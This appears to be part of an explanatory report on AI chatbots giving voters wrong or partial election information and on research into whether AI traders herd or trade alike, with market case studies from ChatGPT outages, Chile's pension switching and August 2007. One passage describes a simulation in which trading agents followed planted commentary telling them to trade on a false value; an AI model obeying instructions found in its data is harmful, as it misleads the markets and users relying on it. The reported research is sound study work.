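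The Dutch chatbots named parties readily, partly because the authority asked them for the best matches. ChatGPT's reluctance a year later may depend on how hard a user pushes. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of that story, NPR tested five chatbots, and four of them listed candidates to vote for when pressed.

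### Wrong deadlines and missing candidates

A chatbot that doesn't take sides can still affect an election by giving people the wrong date. The NPR story also covered a study of such errors, which the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned from the firm Dewey Digital. The researchers copied common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. By late October they had analysed 151,872 answers about 63 close races for Congress and governor.

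In an October sample, 13.9% of chatbot answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have made someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. If the 8% of adults in Pew's survey had each asked one question about how to vote, and used the services in the same proportions as the study did, about one adult in 200 would have received an answer with one of these errors.

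On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. The other four services averaged about 7%, assuming each service answered the same number of questions. Because the rates varied so widely, the overall rate is a poor guide to what a particular person would have read. Which voters the errors affect also matters more than how often errors occur. According to Bot Mutiny, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. If it repeated that answer to everyone in the district who asked, some of them could have been unable to vote in the same close race.

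OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings when NPR asked for comment. Microsoft and Meta gave general statements, and SpaceX did not reply.

The services refused, failed or returned an error on 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Innovating for the Public Good also examined 1.57 million citations and found signs that the services share sources. Local and regional news supplied 17% of citations, compared with 4.6% for campaign websites. When researchers asked about attacks on a candidate, local news rose to 31% of citations and reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%. The change depended on the question rather than the service, so a voter who checks one chatbot against another may get two answers drawn from the same local newspaper. The study tested only attacks on Democratic candidates, so it cannot show whether Republicans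 would fare differently.

An earlier audit had much more favourable results. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* covers nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in two rounds, in late 2025 and early 2026. In the first round, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained errors. In the second, neither made a verifiable factual error. ChatGPT's rate of one in ten in October doesn't necessarily mean that it got worse, because the later study used different questions and also counted outdated answers.

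Answers can also be accurate but incomplete. The States United Democracy Center found that both services directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. CyberScoop, a news site, reported that ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. Someone who sees only some of the names has fewer candidates to choose from, and if everyone who asks sees the same partial list, the missing candidates lose support even though the chatbot recommended no one.

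The error rate therefore depends heavily on whether auditors count omissions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a September study in which nearly a third of answers on voting were incomplete or outdated. Longer answers also leave more room for mistakes. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time.

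The British think tank Demos asked AI services about three real constituencies before the 2026 Scottish election. The services answered 34% of its questions with misinformation, including invented scandals and wrong election dates.

In the Netherlands, local media reported in February that AI-based voting aids for the municipal elections had recommended parties that were not standing. Pieter Heerma, the interior minister, told parliament that such aids remained unreliable even when given very strict instructions, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (2026). One of the aids, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its creator took it offline before the vote. Heerma said he had no figures on how many people had used the aids.

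## Experiments with AI traders

Traders can watch the price and react to one another, so economists have long worried about herding, in which people copy others and disregard their own information. Herding is hard to detect in a real market because nobody knows what information each trader had. Laboratory experiments let researchers control this information, and several research groups have now run them with AI models as the traders.

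### The classic herding experiment

Anderson and Holt ran the first laboratory test in 1997, according to *Learning Through Imitation* (2026). In a version for financial markets, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one at a time. Each gets a private signal about the value that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier traders did but not their signals.

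Suppose the price stays fixed at 50 and the first two traders buy. The third can infer that both had good signals. If hers is bad, it cancels out one of theirs, which leaves a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100. She should therefore buy whatever her signal is, and so should everyone after her, because her purchase reveals nothing about her signal. Economists call this an information cascade. Even when the asset is worthless, there is a 9% chance that the first two traders both get good signals and everyone else follows them into buying it.

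Traders have no reason to copy earlier traders when the price responds to trades. If a market maker raises the price to reflect what each purchase reveals, the price reaches about 84 after two purchases. The third trader, who has a bad signal, still thinks the asset is worth 70, so she sells, and the price then reflects her information.

Copying earlier orders can be profitable again if the market maker knows less than the traders. In another version, the market maker believes there is only a 15% chance that an event has changed the asset's value, while traders who receive signals know that one has. The market maker therefore treats most orders as noise and moves the price slowly, so traders can often profit by following earlier orders.

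### AI models in the same experiment

In 2009, Cipriani and Guarino published results from both versions with a moving price, played by 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated the experiment with four models from three companies, all now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each AI trader saw the price and the earlier trades, and chose what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one.

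When the price reflected every trade, the models followed their own signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. When the price moved slowly, the models did so in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. The models never herded in either version, but they differed widely from one another. In a later presentation of the work, Hansen and Lee (2026) reported that Llama 3 followed its signals 98% of the time in the first version, while Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so less than 40% of the time, worse than the professionals. Those two often acted on one of the signals and declined to trade on the other.

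Hansen and Lee describe following one's own signal as rational, but the models' explanations suggest they did so partly because they overlooked evidence. In nearly two-thirds of the explanations, the model valued the asset using only its own signal, at 70 if the signal was good and 30 if it was bad. In one session, a run of sales pushed the price down to 15.52. A model with a bad signal still valued the asset at 30 and bought it, although the sales were evidence that it was worthless.

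The same habit was costly when the price moved slowly. In one round, the price had risen only to 62 after four purchases and one sale. A trader who took those trades into account would have valued the asset at 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, and bought either way. Claude 3.7 valued it at 70 and 30, so it would have sold on a bad signal. In this version, copying was the most profitable choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never chose it.

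The models did herd once Hansen and Lee told them when herding would be profitable. In the slow-price version, they then copied earlier traders in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Tuning an assistant to make money would presumably have a similar effect, so commercial products may herd more than these general-purpose models did.

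Changing the colours of the signals also affected some models' decisions. When red stood for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards and Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, was unaffected. Whether the payoff was worthless or a million pounds per unit made little difference.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that in a different set of experiments, which are known for producing price bubbles, AI traders relied more than people did on the asset's underlying value and produced no large bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's, which is a disadvantage if many of them trade in the same market.

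### Learning from other traders

Newer models do seem to learn from other traders' trades. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders separate pieces of information that together settled a yes-or-no question. They then traded a security that paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. In the two easiest of four puzzles, the probability of the right answer in the typical market was almost 1, so the traders must have worked out much of one another's information from the price. The probability fell to 0.73 in the third puzzle and to 0.5, no better than chance, in the hardest.

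Galanis ran more markets in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models pooled their information more often in the three easier puzzles but still failed at the hardest, where prices tended to stay near 0.5 instead of moving close to the wrong answer. Human players also tend to struggle with more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Given the improvement on the easier puzzles, the neglect of earlier trades that Hansen and Lee saw is probably not a permanent feature of AI traders.

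Models can also follow other agents too closely. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to recommend songs from a list of 48 newly generated by AI. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some agents could also see how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

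On average, these popularity counts moved the songs' shares of recommendations about nine times as far from what agents chose independently as they had moved people's choices in a well-known experiment. When the list was sorted by popularity, the shift was about four times as large as with people. With a sorted list, the choices of the first thirty agents predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. More capable models were influenced less by the counts, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to music and downloaded it, whereas the models only read lyrics.

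These results may differ from Hansen and Lee's because the tasks were different. Hansen and Lee's traders had a signal with a stated accuracy, so they could easily calculate a value and ignore everything else. The song agents had no comparable number, and an assistant choosing among hundreds of little-known stocks, perhaps while seeing a list of the most popular ones, may be in a similar position.

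### A run on a fund

Sometimes the right decision depends on what other investors are about to do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. Anyone who withdrew got 1 back, but the fund had to sell 1.25 of its assets to pay each of them. If W investors withdrew, each one who stayed received

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

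where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy. At θ = 0.6, an investor who stays gets 1.2 if nobody withdraws but only 0.79 if the other 29 active investors all do. Staying is better only if fewer than 20 withdraw. When θ is below 0.5, everyone should withdraw, and above 0.77 everyone should stay. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, because each investor does best by doing what the others do.

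Anand and colleagues first tried Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. Each investor kept a score for each action at each strength of the economy (θ) and usually took the action with the higher score. After every round, it moved the score of the action it had taken a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. The investors experimented less and less over 500,000 rounds. They coordinated well, all withdrawing when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher. An investor who expected the others to decide by tossing coins would switch at the same point.

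The researchers then added the risk of default. The fund now earned a return of 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. The Q-learning investors kept withdrawing at values of θ up to about 0.85, even where staying was better regardless of what the other investors did.

Investors withdraw because a run of defaults can make staying look worse than it is. At θ = 0.8, staying pays 1.6 on average if everyone stays. Each default cuts an investor's score for staying by a tenth, so five in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from withdrawing. Such a run is rare, but likely to occur at some point in half a million rounds. The investor then starts withdrawing and seldom tries staying again, so it has little chance to discover its mistake. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burnt itself once and then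 avoided cold stoves too. The same default hits everyone who stayed, and each investor who leaves reduces the payoff for the rest, so more of the group starts to withdraw. When investors could recover 0.75 after a default, they no longer withdrew where staying was clearly better.

In other simulations, similar algorithms learn to collude for higher profits. Here they coordinated on an outcome that left all of them worse off.

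The LLM investors, thirty runs of DeepSeek R1, reasoned about each decision instead of learning from past rounds. They worked out almost exactly how many withdrawals would make staying unprofitable, and default risk barely affected their decisions. But they failed to coordinate in the middle range, although all thirty had identical instructions and a randomness setting of zero. Some stayed because they expected the others to choose the best joint outcome. Others withdrew because they expected the rest to be cautious or choose at random, or because they were preparing for the worst. Tiny numerical differences between runs were enough to make their reasoning diverge.

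AI investors that share a model may therefore make different trades when a decision is close, but this random disagreement adds no information. The wording of the instructions also changed the group's overall choices. When Anand and colleagues replaced the story about a fund with an abstract choice between two actions, fewer AI investors chose the equivalent of withdrawing.

When each investor received a slightly different private estimate of θ, all thirty again used the same kind of rule, withdrawing if the estimate fell below a cut-off. At θ = 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed, and the split now reflected their different information.

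### How alike different models trade

Ross and colleagues measured how similarly different models trade, which neither the herding experiment nor the fund experiment did. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they fitted a line to estimate the corrective part of its responses, meaning its reaction to the price gap, and removed it. They then measured how closely the remaining parts matched for each of the 21 pairs of models.

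The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more closely their remaining behaviour matched. A pair's average rating on a chatbot comparison site explained 47% of the variation between pairs, and its average score on a general knowledge and reasoning test explained 58%. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

They also estimated how much of this behaviour would cancel out if many models traded together. The behaviour's variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models they combined. Combining an unlimited number of such models therefore reduces the variance only about as much as combining two independent ones, according to the variance formula for correlated judgments.

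The finding about companies is weaker than it looks. Ross and colleagues list two models from each of four companies, so a panel of seven would contain only three pairs from the same company. A test on so few pairs could easily miss a real effect. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the 21 results are not independent. Weak models may also trade more erratically, which would lower their correlation with other models even if they shared the same underlying habits.

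Using different models can still help, at least compared with running many copies of one. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was right. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of forty copies was no more accurate. Across models from four families, the correlation was 0.40, which would make ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

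Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to the stage of training in which developers steer a model towards answers people prefer. In one family of open models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. The models were small and old, and many of the questions were about common misconceptions, where models are especially likely to make the same mistake.

Stock forecasts show the same tendency, though less reliably. McClellan (2025), in *AI and Financial Fragility*, asked eight models from the United States, Canada, France and China to predict the prices of nine stocks and two index funds from one day to one year ahead. The median covariance was positive for every pair of models, so their forecasts usually moved in the same direction. The lowest average correlation was 0.27, between Claude and Mistral. Daily forecasts were the most similar.

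The models' forecasts may have agreed because they were accurate, which McClellan did not check. The test covered only five periods for each time span, and correlations based on so few forecasts can be high by chance. Every model also had the stock's previous price. If the correlations compare predicted prices instead of predicted changes, next-day forecasts would look alike just because they stayed close to that price.

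### When every trader reads the same thing

Ross and colleagues simulated a market for 100 rounds and found that AI traders helped or harmed prices depending on what they read. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders were AI agents, all running on the same model, and the rest were noise traders who bought and sold at random. The AI agents could see a slightly inaccurate estimate of the asset's value.

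With no noise traders left, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, all lower than in a market of noise traders alone. Gemini had the lowest error because it placed the largest orders for a given gap between price and value, not because it was the most capable model. But noise traders, who trade at random, are an easy standard to beat, so the result does not show that AI agents would improve a market of human professionals.

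The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, each containing a claim that the value estimate was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. When only AI agents traded, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. With neutral commentary, every order from all three models moved the price towards the true value.

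This was a harsh test. The commentary was unanimous and included instructions, so the result partly measures how readily agents obey text they find in their data. The simulation also had none of the informed traders who usually bet against such mistakes in a real market.

Reading the same documents can make traders act alike even when the documents aren't misleading. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Song (2026) tested agents that look up documents before they trade. The agents all had the same cryptocurrency prices and could not communicate. As the share of documents they had in common rose from none to all, the average correlation between their trades rose from 0.04 to 0.41. By the same variance formula, a huge crowd of such agents would be equivalent to about 25 independent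 traders at the lower correlation and between two and three at the higher one. The agents' average profits did not consistently improve.

Song tested the agents on past prices, so their trades could not move the market. Still, the low starting figure is encouraging because it suggests that agents with the same price data can trade quite differently if they read different things. Robinhood's in-app agents all start with the same data feeds, so how differently they trade may depend heavily on what else they read.

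*Homogeneous AI Traders, Endogenous Liquidity, and Phase Reversals in Tail Risk* simulates markets in which AI traders can share signals, learning rules or risk limits. Shared signals mainly made periods of market stress last longer, and shared learning rules made them more frequent, while shared risk limits had little effect on their own. In some fast-moving markets, greater similarity reduced the worst losses because a jump in volatility forced all the traders to cut their positions before prices moved further.

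### Why ignoring the crowd is not enough

Hansen and Lee found that AI traders rarely copy one another, but other experiments found that they trade alike. Both can be true, because traders who don't copy one another can still trade alike if their information isn't independent. Hansen and Lee made the information independent by drawing a separate signal for each trader.

Suppose a hundred traders all receive the same signal because their assistants read the same article. If they follow it and ignore one another, they would score perfectly on Hansen and Lee's measure, but whenever the article is wrong, all of them are wrong. This is correlated trading rather than herding, and it can happen without any contact between the traders.

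Paying attention to other traders can make a shared source of information more dangerous. In the version of the classic experiment in which the price reflects every trade, suppose five traders in a row have the same favorable signal, but they and the market maker assume that each signal is independent. Each purchase then looks like new evidence, and the price climbs from 50 to 70, 84, 93, 97 and 99, although a single signal justifies only 70. A trader who ignored the earlier purchases would have seen no profit in buying above 70. Newer models' greater skill at reading prices therefore helps when traders have different information, but could worsen mispricing when they unknowingly share it.

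Agreement of this kind also appears sooner than a cascade, which needs time to build. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) found that AI agents in a simulated freight market reached an extreme consensus on the first day. Whether it lasted depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded to the agents' choices. A rising share price should likewise discourage later buyers, but only if their assistants respond to it. The same study cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, while people made more varied choices.

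Herding, where traders copy one another, can look the same in real trading records as reliance on a shared source, since both produce a burst of similar orders. ChatGPT outages offer one way to separate them, because traders lose a shared source but can still watch one another.

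## Market records: ChatGPT outages, pension advice, robo-advisers and trading algorithms

If ChatGPT makes investors trade alike, share prices should move together less when it goes offline.

### Twenty-one outages

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, tested this prediction on American shares using the 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with stock market hours. The overlaps ranged from 16 minutes to a whole trading day and totalled about 35 hours. For each of 2,340 stocks, the study compares every five-minute interval during an outage with the same clock time on the five previous trading days. This accounts for differences in trading activity between stocks and between times of day.

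The trading records do not identify customers, so the study picks out individuals' trades by price. Brokers usually fill individuals' orders off the exchange, at a fraction of a cent better than the best quoted price.

| During outages | Change |
|---|---|
| Shares traded by individuals | −5.6% |
| Number of trades by individuals | −6.3% |
| Price impact (how far the price moves after a trade) | −15% |
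| Effective spread (a measure of the cost of trading) | −4.4% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

The last three rows matter most for herding. The study splits each stock's return into the market's return, the difference between its industry's return and the market's, and the remainder. Investors who make different mistakes about different companies mostly affect single stocks, but if a chatbot gives everyone the same gloomy reading of the economy, people sell many stocks at once and the whole market falls. A chatbot outage should therefore calm the market as a whole more than it calms individual stocks, as the table shows.

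Stocks in the same industry also moved together less during outages. After subtracting what chance would produce, the strongest common pattern within an industry explained 14.1% of the variation in its stocks' five-minute returns during outages, compared with 20.8% on ordinary days.

The study also tests whether the shared trading was well informed. On ordinary days, when individuals were mostly selling a stock, its price tended to keep falling for about 15 minutes and then recover over the next three to five days. Well-informed selling should lower a price permanently, so Xiaoxue He concludes that these investors were overreacting together. The pattern was weaker during outages. When individuals were mostly buying, prices showed no such reversal.

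### How strong is the case for herding?

The study has no record of what anyone asked ChatGPT, what it answered or which accounts traded afterwards, so the link between a shared answer and a shared trade is an inference. The measures that test this link most directly give the weakest results. The balance between individuals' buying and selling was no more lopsided when ChatGPT was working than during outages, as it should have been if ChatGPT pushes people to the same side of a trade. The most common pattern in individuals' orders across the whole market was also about equally strong with and without ChatGPT.

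The balance between buying and selling swung less from one interval to the next when ChatGPT was available, which Xiaoxue He interprets as coordination. But the balance also swings less when more people are trading, even if they trade independently, so the extra trades probably explain part of this.

Several other results are significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if outages had no effect, chance would still produce differences this large up to one time in ten. These results include the weaker reversal after selling and one of the two measures of how closely stocks moved together. The result for stocks moving together is no longer significant even at that level when the study excludes outages that began before 10 a.m.

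A bigger problem is that the comparison days always come before the outage, so the results depend on what else was happening that week. For the outage of 20 March 2023, the comparison days fell in the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when markets were unusually turbulent. For the outage on the afternoon of 26 December 2024, they included the afternoon of 18 December, when the Federal Reserve announced its interest rate decision and the S&P 500 fell by nearly 3%. Shares would have been calmer during both outages than on the comparison days even if ChatGPT had been working. These two outages account for about 15% of all the outage time. The study includes a test that removes outages on days with certain scheduled economic news, but not comparison days with such news.

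Xiaoxue He also ran a placebo test, which treats the day before each outage as if it were the outage. Most of the effects disappeared, as they should if ChatGPT caused them. The published tests cover company and industry volatility but not market-level volatility, which changed the most. Market-level volatility fell by more than a quarter, which is also hard to reconcile with the other changes. Individuals' trading volume fell by 5.6%, and they account for only part of all trading, so each missing trade would need to have a large effect on volatility.

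The timing of the outages is another reason for doubt. Seven of the 21 happened before ChatGPT could search the web, when it had no information about the day's news. It could still have given many people the same general view of a company, but it is harder to see how it could have coordinated their trades within minutes.

An outage also takes the tool away from professional analysts and programmers, not only from amateur investors doing research, and some people may trade less because their working day has been disrupted. Conversely, some investors presumably switched to Claude or Gemini, which would make the measured effect too small. Xiaoxue He therefore calls the estimates conservative, but that holds only if the comparison days were otherwise similar to the outage days.

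Other researchers have drawn more favourable conclusions from similar evidence. According to Xiaoxue He, Cheng and colleagues also used unexpected outages and found that ChatGPT helps people trade on better information. Ecker and colleagues studied users' queries and found both better-informed trading and higher trading costs. These two findings are consistent, because market makers charge more when they suspect that the other trader knows something they do not. Trading costs could therefore have fallen during outages because investors were less informed without ChatGPT, rather than because they herded less.

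The outage study is good evidence that individuals already use ChatGPT when they trade, but only suggestive evidence that ChatGPT makes them trade alike. Rerunning the study with comparison days before and after each outage would help test the second claim, and records from a broker that could see both the advice and the orders would help more.

### One adviser and Chile's pension savings

Chile offers a much clearer case of shared advice, though the advice came from people, not an AI. Chilean workers must put 10% of their taxable income, up to a limit, into a personal pension account. For more than two decades they have been able to choose among five funds, from A (mostly shares) to E (almost entirely Chilean bonds), and they can switch at any time. In 2011, a firm called Felices y Forrados ("Happy and Loaded") began telling subscribers when to switch, for about $20 a year. It sent every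 subscriber the same recommendation, with little explanation, and became popular through social media.

*Coordinated Noise Trading* (Da, Larrain and colleagues, 2016) studied the pension adviser's first 15 recommendations, all of which were to move everything from fund A to fund E or back. Savers responded by moving between $1 billion and $5 billion at a time, or 10–20% of the funds' assets. Chile's stock market was too small to absorb this easily. When savers moved $2.5 billion, the pension funds had to trade about $395 million of Chilean shares, while the whole market normally traded about $205 million a day.

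On the first day after a recommendation, Chilean shares moved about 1% in the recommended direction, relative to shares worldwide. The effect disappeared within 15 trading days, which suggests that the price moved because so many people were trading, not because the firm knew something about what the shares were worth.

Da and colleagues checked whether the firm and the market were both reacting to the same news. The firm tended to recommend whichever had just had a good week, shares or bonds. The researchers used this tendency to find 17 dates between 2003 and 2006, before the firm existed, when it would probably have recommended a switch. Nothing unusual happened to prices after those dates. The firm's actual recommendations also had more than twice as large an effect later on, when it had more followers. These checks make the Chilean evidence considerably stronger than the evidence from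 outages.

Someone who followed the firm's advice from its first recommendation in July 2011 until March 2014 would have earned 26.5%, compared with 15.8% in fund A and 21.0% in fund E. But hardly anyone was following the firm when it made that profitable first recommendation. Someone who began with the fifth, in March 2012, when the firm was becoming known, would have done worse than by staying in either fund.

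Most of the price change came on the first day, but the heavier trading lasted about two weeks. Pension funds carried out a switch four business days after the request, so other investors had time to trade ahead of them. A rule meant to calm the market barred each fund from moving more than 5% of its assets in a day, and later requests had to wait. This may have made the problem worse, because a saver who expected others to switch had a reason to submit a request early. In *Destabilizing Financial Advice* (2018), the published version of the study, Da and colleagues conclude that these restrictions increased the flows.

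The pension funds protected themselves by holding more cash, which made it easier to pay for sudden switches but left less money invested for the long term. Da and colleagues estimate that a shift of ten percentage points into or out of cash costs a saver the equivalent of 0.1% a month. They assume that returns on risky investments have a standard deviation of 20% a month. That is closer to a normal figure for a year, so a cost of 0.1% a year may be more realistic. Everyone in the funds bore this cost, including people who had never heard of Felices y Forrados.

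The advice also affected the currency. Fund A held about three-quarters of its money abroad, so moving into or out of it meant selling or buying pesos. *Pension Fund Flows, Exchange Rates, and Covered Interest Rate Parity* (Aldunate, Da and colleagues, 2023) examined 82 recommendations between 2011 and 2020 and found that a switch between share and bond funds moved the peso by 0.59% against the dollar over a few days. It also found that 45% of all transfers between March 2014 and February 2020 were consistent with the firm's advice. That figure counts anyone who moved between the recommended funds within about two weeks of the advice taking effect. The firm issued a recommendation roughly every two weeks from 2018, so the figure probably includes some people who switched for their own reasons.

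Chile was unusual in giving savers so much freedom to switch funds. *Effects of fund switches for Chilean pension members and their macroeconomic/financial impact* (Mosher and Antolin, 2020) compared 30 jurisdictions and found that seven limit how often savers can change funds within one provider. Mexico, for example, makes them wait three years.

Chile's government eventually acted against both the adviser and the switching. An April 2021 law set new requirements for pension advisers, and the country's financial regulators issued joint rules that July, according to the Financial Market Commission, CMF (2021). Felices y Forrados closed that year because it could not meet the new capital requirements, and in 2023 the courts found it guilty of false advertising.

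From April 2027, ten age-based funds will replace the current five, and savers will no longer be able to move their compulsory savings between funds. Osvaldo Macías, a former pensions regulator, said that people who had tried to anticipate the market lost money or earned less than if they had not switched, according to Cooperativa's *Se aproxima el fin de los multifondos de pensiones y su reemplazo* (2026).

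### Rules that trade against the market

The new Chilean funds are target-date funds, according to Chambers' *Key Dates of the Chilean Pension Reform*. A target-date fund holds a mix of shares and bonds for people retiring around a certain year, and shifts towards bonds as that year approaches. Millions of Americans already save this way. They follow a shared rule even more closely than the Chilean savers followed their adviser, because the fund applies the rule for them.

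But the rule works in the opposite direction. Suppose a fund aims to hold 60% shares, and has $60 in shares and $40 in bonds. If shares rise by 10%, it has $66 in shares out of a total of $106. Its target is now $63.60, so it sells $2.40 of shares and buys bonds. If shares fall by 10%, it buys $2.40 of shares instead. In general, if bond prices stay the same, the fund sells shares worth

w(1 − w)r

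for each dollar it held at the start, where w is the target share of stocks and r is the return on stocks. When r is negative, so is the result, which means that the fund buys. The amount is largest when the fund is half in stocks. A fund for young people that holds 90% in stocks sells only 90 cents per $100 after a 10% rise.

*Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics* (Parker, Schoar and Sun, 2023) looked for this effect in American markets. It found that target-date funds rebalance within a few months of a gap opening between the returns on shares and bonds. The funds take money out of the stock funds they hold when shares have done well, and put money in when shares have done badly. Stocks in which target-date funds have a large indirect stake then earn lower returns than other stocks after a strong market, and higher returns after a weak one.

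Correlated trading by target-date funds probably steadies the stock market. Many individual investors buy stock funds after prices have risen, while target-date funds sell stocks after a rise and buy them after a fall. Parker and colleagues suggest that further growth in these and similar products may reduce stock market volatility. But the funds have to sell bonds to buy stocks in a falling market, so they may shift some of the pressure to bond prices.

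People are most tempted to abandon such a rule when the market falls sharply. In *Target date funds as asset market stabilizers*, Parker and Sun use evidence from the pandemic and, as the title suggests, see the funds as stabilizing. It probably helps that many savers in these funds pay little attention to them, since someone who does not check her pension during a crash will not interrupt a fund that is buying shares.

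### Do robo-advisers' clients trade alike?

A robo-adviser that keeps each client's money in a fixed mix rebalances by the same arithmetic as a target-date fund, buying shares after they fall. Clients with the same target will trade at the same time and in the same direction. Clients with different targets will also trade in the same direction, though in different amounts. By this reasoning, their similar trades should dampen a fall.

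The evidence on target-date funds only partly supports this, because a robo-adviser's clients have more opportunities to intervene. Suppose a robo-adviser manages $1 billion with a target of 60% in shares, and shares fall by 20%. The rule buys $48 million of shares to restore the target. But if clients with a tenth of the money panic and withdraw everything, the adviser has to sell their shares, which were worth $60 million before the fall and are now worth $48 million. The remaining clients' accounts buy $43.2 million, so the robo-adviser sells a net $4.8 million. Withdrawals of a tenth of the money are therefore enough to cancel the steadying effect.

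To find out what happens in a real crash, researchers would need to separate the robo-adviser's rule-based trades from those made by clients who overrode the rule. Comparing only the accounts that stayed open would make robo-advisers look steadier than they are.

The company can also change the rule for everyone. Many human financial advisers follow model portfolios published by large asset managers, which work in much the same way. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that BlackRock had adjusted some of its models and triggered a wave of buying and selling. The direction of those trades depends on the company's latest opinion, as it did with Felices y Forrados. (Robo-advisers may also have their own reasons for preferring certain products, which is a separate problem.)

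An LLM-based assistant could behave either way. If a client asks it to keep 60% of her savings in shares, it will buy when shares fall. If she asks it every morning whether to get out of the market, and it relies on recent returns and headlines, it may behave more like the Chilean adviser.

### August 2007 and borrowed money

In the week of 6 August 2007, a group of American hedge funds that chose stocks by computer suffered the largest losses in their history. They bought shares their models ranked as good value and bet against those they ranked badly, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have made little difference. David Viniar, then chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Even one move of that size would be practically impossible if returns followed a normal distribution, so the funds' models had clearly underestimated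 the risk.

*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) suggested that one large fund or trading desk had to close its positions quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more collateral. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned. When it bought back shares it had bet against, it raised the prices of shares those funds had bet against too. The other funds lost money on both sides, and some had to cut their own positions.

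Borrowing can reverse the rule used by target-date funds, making a fund sell after its investments fall. Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own money, borrows another $70 million, and wants to keep its investments at eight times its own money. If the investments fall by 3%, it loses $2.4 million and has $7.6 million of its own left. Eight times that is $60.8 million, but it still holds $77.6 million, so it has to sell $16.8 million, more than a fifth of its investments.

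The same formula, w(1 − w)r, applies here. With w at 8 and r at −0.03, the fund sells $1.68 of shares for each dollar of its own money. A fund without debt has w between 0 and 1, so it buys after a fall. Once w is above 1, 1 − w is negative and the fund sells after a fall. Both funds are only trying to keep a fixed proportion, but the value of w determines whether their trades steady prices or make them fall further. The hedge funds also bet against shares, which complicates the calculation but doesn't change the basic problem.

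Khandani and Lo (2011) later narrowed down the timing to a small wave of selling on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a larger one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. They also simulated a simple market-making strategy, which profits by trading with people who are in a hurry to buy or sell. It made money before and after that week but lost heavily during it. They infer that from 8 August, some of the firms that normally trade this way withdrew their money, leaving fewer buyers when the funds needed them.

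Khandani and Lo reconstructed these events without the funds' own trading records. They simulated strategies of the kind the funds were known to use and compared the results with data on hedge fund returns. The timing fits their explanation well, but they could not identify the fund that sold first.

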